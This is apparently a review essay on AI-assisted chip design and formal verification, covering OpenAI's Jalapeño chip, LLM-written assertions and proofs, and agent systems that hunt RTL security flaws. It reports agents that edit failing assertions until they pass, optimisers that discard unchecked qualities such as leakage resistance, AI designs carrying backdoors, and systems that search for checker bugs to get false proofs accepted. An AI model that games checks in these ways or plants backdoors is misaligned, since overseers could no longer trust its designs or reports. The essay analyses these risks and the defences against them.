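The most prominent example is Jalapeño, a processor for running language models that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that samples were running in the lab at the intended speed and power. Fortune (2026) reported that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it.

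OpenAI says that its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process" but doesn't specify which parts. Tom's Hardware considered it unclear how extensively the companies had used AI. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't describe any verification. Working samples are good evidence that the design has no error that stops it from running the programs they have run. They are much weaker evidence about rare errors, since the first Pentiums also worked well in ordinary use.

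### AI in the industry's own tools

Companies that sell chip-design software are adding agents to it. In September 2026, Synopsys introduced Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models and data. Synopsys planned to make it generally available by the end of the year, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026). Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that Synopsys is also developing a specialised model with OpenAI. The same article includes a forecast that AI will shorten the usual design cycle of 18 to 24 months to less than a year.

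Siemens is more cautious in Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, which presents the AI results of its 2026 survey. It advises companies to connect AI to their existing tools, keep human oversight and record how each result was produced. Of the 604 participants, 82.8% reported using AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across their verification work.

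The first figure probably overstates the use of language models, because the survey's definition of AI also includes older machine-learning and optimisation methods. Neither figure shows how many chips AI has designed. The most common uses of AI were finding the causes of errors, writing tests and analysing coverage. The main obstacles were difficulty connecting AI to existing tools, data quality, and doubts about whether engineers could trust or understand the results.

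## When AI also writes the properties and the proofs

Architect Labs had one AI system write Redwood's design, its tests and its formal verification. How much this weakens the result depends on which parts of a proof the AI supplies. When a model checker uses an invariant I to prove a property P under assumptions A about the inputs, it shows that P holds in every state the design can reach while its inputs satisfy A. This conclusion includes P and A but not I, so it doesn't matter who proposed I. If I is wrong, the induction fails and P stays unproved. But the induction can still succeed if P or A is wrong, and the result is a true theorem that doesn't express what the designers wanted.

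The power-saving version of the four-entry queue needed the helper property that `full` is 1 exactly when `count` is 4. If an AI system instead proposes that `count` is never 3, the tool disproves it by producing a run of three pushes. But the tool would accept, without proof, the assumption that hid the overflow in the queue with the late flag.

| Mistake by the AI system | What the checker does |
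|---|---|
| A helper invariant or a proof step is false | Rejects the proof |
| An assertion contradicts the intended behaviour | Fails a correct design, and passes a design with the same mistake |
| An assertion is too weak | Passes the correct design and some faulty ones |
| An assumption excludes inputs that occur | Passes designs that go wrong on those inputs |

### Helpers that a checker can reject

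In November 2026, Ding and colleagues used language models to search for helper assertions on designs up to 29 times as large as any in earlier work of this kind. Their system, AFRA, gives a model the design, the properties and a commercial proof engine. The model writes helpers, the engine tries to prove them and the properties together by induction, and the model uses the counterexamples to revise its helpers.

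This basic procedure proved an average of 14% of the properties on five families of commercial designs. A helper that relates distant parts of a circuit often needs information that no existing signal holds, so Ding and colleagues let the model add registers that record past events, such as the number and order of packets. That raised the average to 36.7%. They then had the engine search for spurious loops, the cycles of unreachable states that defeat k-induction, and gave these to the model before any other counterexamples, which raised the average to 74.2%.

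AFRA with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol proved an average of 80.5% of the properties across all 13 design families, compared with 36.4% for the same model in an ordinary coding agent. These averages give a family with three properties the same weight as one with 288. If every property counts equally, AFRA's share is about 64%.

None of this requires trust in the model. AFRA rejects any extra code that drives or constrains the circuit. At the end, it takes only the model's file of assertions, confirms that the file adds no assumptions, attaches it to a fresh copy of the design, and has the engine prove everything again. The engine disproved 0.9% of the proposed helpers by finding runs from reset that violated them, and none of these helpers was used in a finished proof. The proof for one unit of a commercial processor used 994 helpers, and its validity does not depend on an engineer reading them.

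Repeating a finished proof is also quick. For the ten commercial tasks that AFRA solved completely, the engine took between 1.6 and 21 minutes with the helpers, although it had found no complete proof on its own in 12 hours. A team can therefore rerun the proofs after every change to the design.

But people had written or reviewed all 587 properties. Ding and colleagues point out that approving a chip would also require a comprehensive set of assertions, which AFRA isn't meant to write.

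### Assertions that pass without detecting faults

In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models write assertions. They collected 83 open-source designs with their specifications and made 20 faulty versions of each design. Each version contained one small error, such as two swapped connections or a changed constant, and an equivalence checker confirmed that it behaved differently from the original. Six models then wrote assertions from the specification alone. A proof engine tried to prove these assertions on the correct design, and Wu and colleagues counted how many of the errors the proved assertions detected.

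| Model | Assertions proved, of those with valid syntax | Share of the design in their cones of influence | Share that the proofs used | Errors detected in one run | Errors detected with three runs merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 of 38 | 65.7% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 of 30 | 61.7% | 22.5% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 of 20 | 62.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
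| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 of 22 | 58.7% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 8 of 18 | 54.9% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 13 | 37.3% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

In a single run, even the best model's assertions missed 88% of the inserted errors. The assertions' cones of influence covered most of the logic, but the proofs used only about a quarter of it. Much of the rest could therefore change without making any assertion fail. All six models are about a year old or older, and newer ones may do better. Small inserted errors are also only a rough substitute for designers' mistakes.

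Feedback seems to help a lot. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) tested assertions that GPT 5.4 wrote for seven designs, using 20 mutants per round. If the assertions detected fewer than 85% of the valid mutants, the model was given the undetected ones and tried again. The share detected reached 90% to 100% on six designs, four of them in the first round. On a memory controller it was still only 36.8% in the fourth round, partly because some mutants changed timings in ways that had no visible effect within the 500 cycles the proof covered. The two studies used different designs and mutants, and the model in this one could read the RTL, so the gap between 12% and 90% does not measure the effect of feedback alone.

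Access to the RTL also creates a risk that mutation testing can't detect. If the original design is wrong and the assertions describe it faithfully, they will catch nearly every mutant but miss the original error.

*LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (Mali and Karfa, 2026) shows how easily assertions can copy a fault. Mali and Karfa used a 4-bit adder whose full adders passed on a carry only if both operand bits were 1, so they dropped the carry when one operand bit and the incoming carry were 1. This adder computes 1 + 3 as 0. A language model wrote 14 assertions from the faulty RTL, and only five of them held for a correct adder.

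Mali and Karfa also counted the vacuous assertions that two published generators produced for two designs. The vacuous share ranged from 22% (39 of 180) to 33% (75 of 224). Many of these assertions named signals that did not exist in the RTL, so nothing could ever trigger them. The tool's formal coverage figure was still at least 70% in all four cases.

Some systems rewrite an assertion when it fails. Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, describe an agent called ProofLoop that gets up to three attempts to make its assertions pass, and may change their conditions "to match observed behavior". They report 82% functional correctness, but define this as the share of assertions that the engine proves on the given design. That is reasonable if the design is known to be right. On a new design, a counterexample may be the first sign of a bug, and an agent that edits the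 assertion until it passes would remove that sign. In a software example from *LiveFMBench* (2026), a model had to prove that every element of an array was 0. It wrote an assertion that also allowed the value 1, and the verifier accepted it.

### The case for trusting an untrusted designer

Suppose a company receives a finished processor design from an AI system that it has no reason to trust, together with machine-checked proofs. There is a good case for relying on the proofs. If the design contained a backdoor that opens when a 64-bit register holds one particular value, a billion random tests would have a chance of about one in 18 billion of triggering it. A proof that the processor refines its ISA would fail, because the ISA doesn't allow the backdoor's behaviour. The company would not have to understand the circuit or guess the designer's motives. But the argument needs four premises:

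1. The reference is right.
2. The reference covers everything that matters to the users.
3. The model behind the proof fits the manufactured chip.
4. The checker accepts only valid proofs.

If all four are true, it doesn't matter who or what designed the chip.

### When the design and the reference share a mistake

A reference is least reliable when the same AI model wrote both it and the design. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which is about software, explains that a builder who misunderstands a requirement can write a program and tests that agree but are both wrong. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a case, also from software. The model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in an engineering calculation and used the misreading in both its program and its expected results. The program passed the model's own tests but failed four of five outside checks.

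Asking a second model to write the reference gives limited protection, because both models can make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated a classic software experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents to the same specification. It found 429 cases of programs failing together, compared with about 115 expected if their mistakes had been independent. Most of the errors came from weaknesses in the shared specification.

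A model that reads a faulty design can also copy its errors into the properties it writes. In a software study, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote formal specifications for faulty programs. When a faulty program passed, it was usually because the model had followed the program instead of the stated requirement. For chips, the results were mixed when Wu and colleagues gave models a faulty design as well as its specification. This helped on some designs, including an encryption core, because the model could find where the two disagreed. On larger designs, such as the openMSP430 processor, the assertions detected fewer errors, apparently because the model treated the faulty behaviour as intended. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* distinguishes systems that write assertions before the RTL exists from those that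 need the RTL. The first approach is safer for an untrusted design.

The remedy is to get the reference from someone other than the designer. This is often practical because a reference can be much shorter than the design, like the 59 properties that Reid wrote for Arm. An established ISA already has a well-tested specification. For a new kind of accelerator like VerTQ, whose detailed specification Design Conductor wrote itself, someone has to review that specification line by line. If the reviewer misses an error, a design with the same error can still be proved correct.

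### Optimisation and whatever the reference leaves out

A human designer who reads an incomplete specification fills in some gaps from experience. An AI system that searches for the fastest design will do this only if its instructions or training lead it to. Suppose it tries thousands of versions and keeps the fastest one that passes every check. If a desirable quality makes the design slower and no check tests for it, the system will discard versions with that quality in favor of faster ones.

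Suppose 5% of the four-cycle multiplications in the multiplier with a shortcut for 0 have an operand equal to 1. Adding a one-cycle shortcut for 1 reduces their average time to 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85 cycles. The search will therefore adopt it, even though it breaks the leakage contract. A human designer might do the same, but a wider search will find more such shortcuts, even if no one intends to leak secrets.

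Anyone who notices a missing quality can add it to the checks. When Design Conductor produced slow processors, its developers added a limit on cycles per instruction. Some properties cover many problems, including ones nobody has thought of. Contractual noninterference is one example. Lau and colleagues use it in their Granite proof, whose users don't have to trust the contract.

The company can also restrict what the AI system may change. If the system may change only the gates between registers, and an equivalence check matches every register with trusted RTL, the new circuit behaves the same as the RTL in every cycle. The AI system can then affect only physical qualities such as area, power and delays within a cycle. But it can no longer improve the pipeline or the predictors, where much of a processor's speed comes from.

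Neither reply establishes that a reference covers everything that matters, because no tool has a list of what matters to people. This premise is the weakest of the four for a complete processor, and a strong optimiser weakens it further. It is much safer for a narrow-purpose block, such as an adder inside a trusted processor.

### The silicon and the checker

A proof about RTL doesn't cover an overstressed transistor like the one in Cougar Point, or a trojan that someone at the factory adds by changing the doping. The company can reduce this gap by repeating the equivalence check, DRC, LVS and timing analysis on the delivered files, with its own copies of the tools. It can also measure the finished chips.

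AI can do part of this measurement. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that design experiments, run them on a processor and work out properties relevant to Spectre, such as how many return addresses the processor can predict. On the XuanTie C910, a commercial RISC-V processor, the researchers could check the answers to 16 questions against public RTL, manuals and earlier studies. The agents were right in 81.3% of attempts, and answered 15 of the 16 questions correctly at least once in five attempts.

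During development, the agent that interpreted the measurements sometimes accepted an explanation without the controls needed to rule out others. Lyu and colleagues therefore added an ordinary program that compares the raw data with predictions recorded before the experiment. This resembles AFRA's use of a proof engine. Unlike a proof, measurements cover only some conditions on some chips, so they can't establish that the model fits, but they are still necessary. In 2018 the RISC-V Foundation said that no RISC-V chip announced by then was susceptible to Spectre or Meltdown, and researchers later demonstrated Spectre attacks on the C910 and another commercial RISC-V processor.

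A software benchmark, *SWE-Proof* (2026), addresses a similar gap. In its strictest tests, a proof counts only if at least two of three auditors also agree that the verified implementation corresponds to the actual patch.

The checker is the easiest part to defend, although an AI designer makes its bugs more dangerous. An honest engineer is unlikely to write a false proof that triggers a bug in the checker, but a system that searches for anything the checker will accept might find one. The company can protect itself by running the checker on its own machines, requiring certificates that a small program can replay, and using two independently developed checkers. It should also make sure that the design it checks is the one it will manufacture, as AFRA does by starting from a fresh copy. The program that translates Verilog into logic needs the same scrutiny, since every later step relies on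 it.

### AI search for hardware flaws

AI also helps the people who check chips. AFRA proved properties that a commercial engine had left unresolved. Merging three runs nearly doubled the share of errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro's assertions detected. Companies that keep their RTL secret may prefer a model they can run themselves. Ding and colleagues trained an open model with 27 billion parameters. In AFRA, it proved 32.7% of the properties, more than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 proved in an ordinary coding agent.

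Until recently, AI had found far more flaws in software than in chips. Earlier in 2026, Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* said that nobody had yet reported a notable hardware vulnerability found by an AI model. Arteris, which sells tools for hardware security, gave the shortage of public designs as one reason. GitHub has 395 million public software repositories, while the OpenCores archive has fewer than 900 hardware designs.

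In November, *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) presented a system of agents that looks for flaws in the RTL of roots of trust, the components that check a computer's software as it starts. One agent studies the project, others look for flaws in each file, a reviewer tries to refute what they find, and another agent writes a test that triggers the flaw in the unmodified code. One scan of the 23,500 lines of RTL in the top level of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip cost $146 and ended with five findings, each with a working test. The project's maintainers confirmed all five as previously unknown security bugs.

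This is good evidence that AI can find real flaws in RTL before or after a chip goes into production, but it comes from one scan of one design. The tests simulated single modules, not the whole chip. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding details until the maintainers have fixed the bugs, so outsiders can't judge how serious the bugs are. The other 59 of Mjolnir's 64 confirmed findings were in firmware, and Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) also describes a firmware flaw. These findings are evidence about software that runs on chips, not about the circuits.

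Models also find flaws more easily than they repair them. *SecRTL-Bench* (2026) tested models on security flaws inserted into real RTL designs and found that they were much better at diagnosing the flaws than at fixing them. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026), a model correctly identified two flaws but could not repair them after several attempts. The model also reported vulnerabilities in two modules that had no known weakness.

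Mjolnir's agents also depended on a reference, a threat model of at most 90 lines that lists what the chip must protect and whom it may trust. In tests on firmware, maintainers judged all 24 of Mjolnir's findings to be real. When the researchers removed the threat model, the share judged real fell to 76%.

A clean scan is weak evidence that a design has no flaws. MacDonald and colleagues tested Mjolnir on firmware with 34 known security bugs, all fixed after the models' training data ended. It found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, the agents noticed 18, but the reviewers wrongly dismissed eight. Many of the bugs Mjolnir missed with both models violated an outside standard or a requirement about what the hardware must preserve across a reset.
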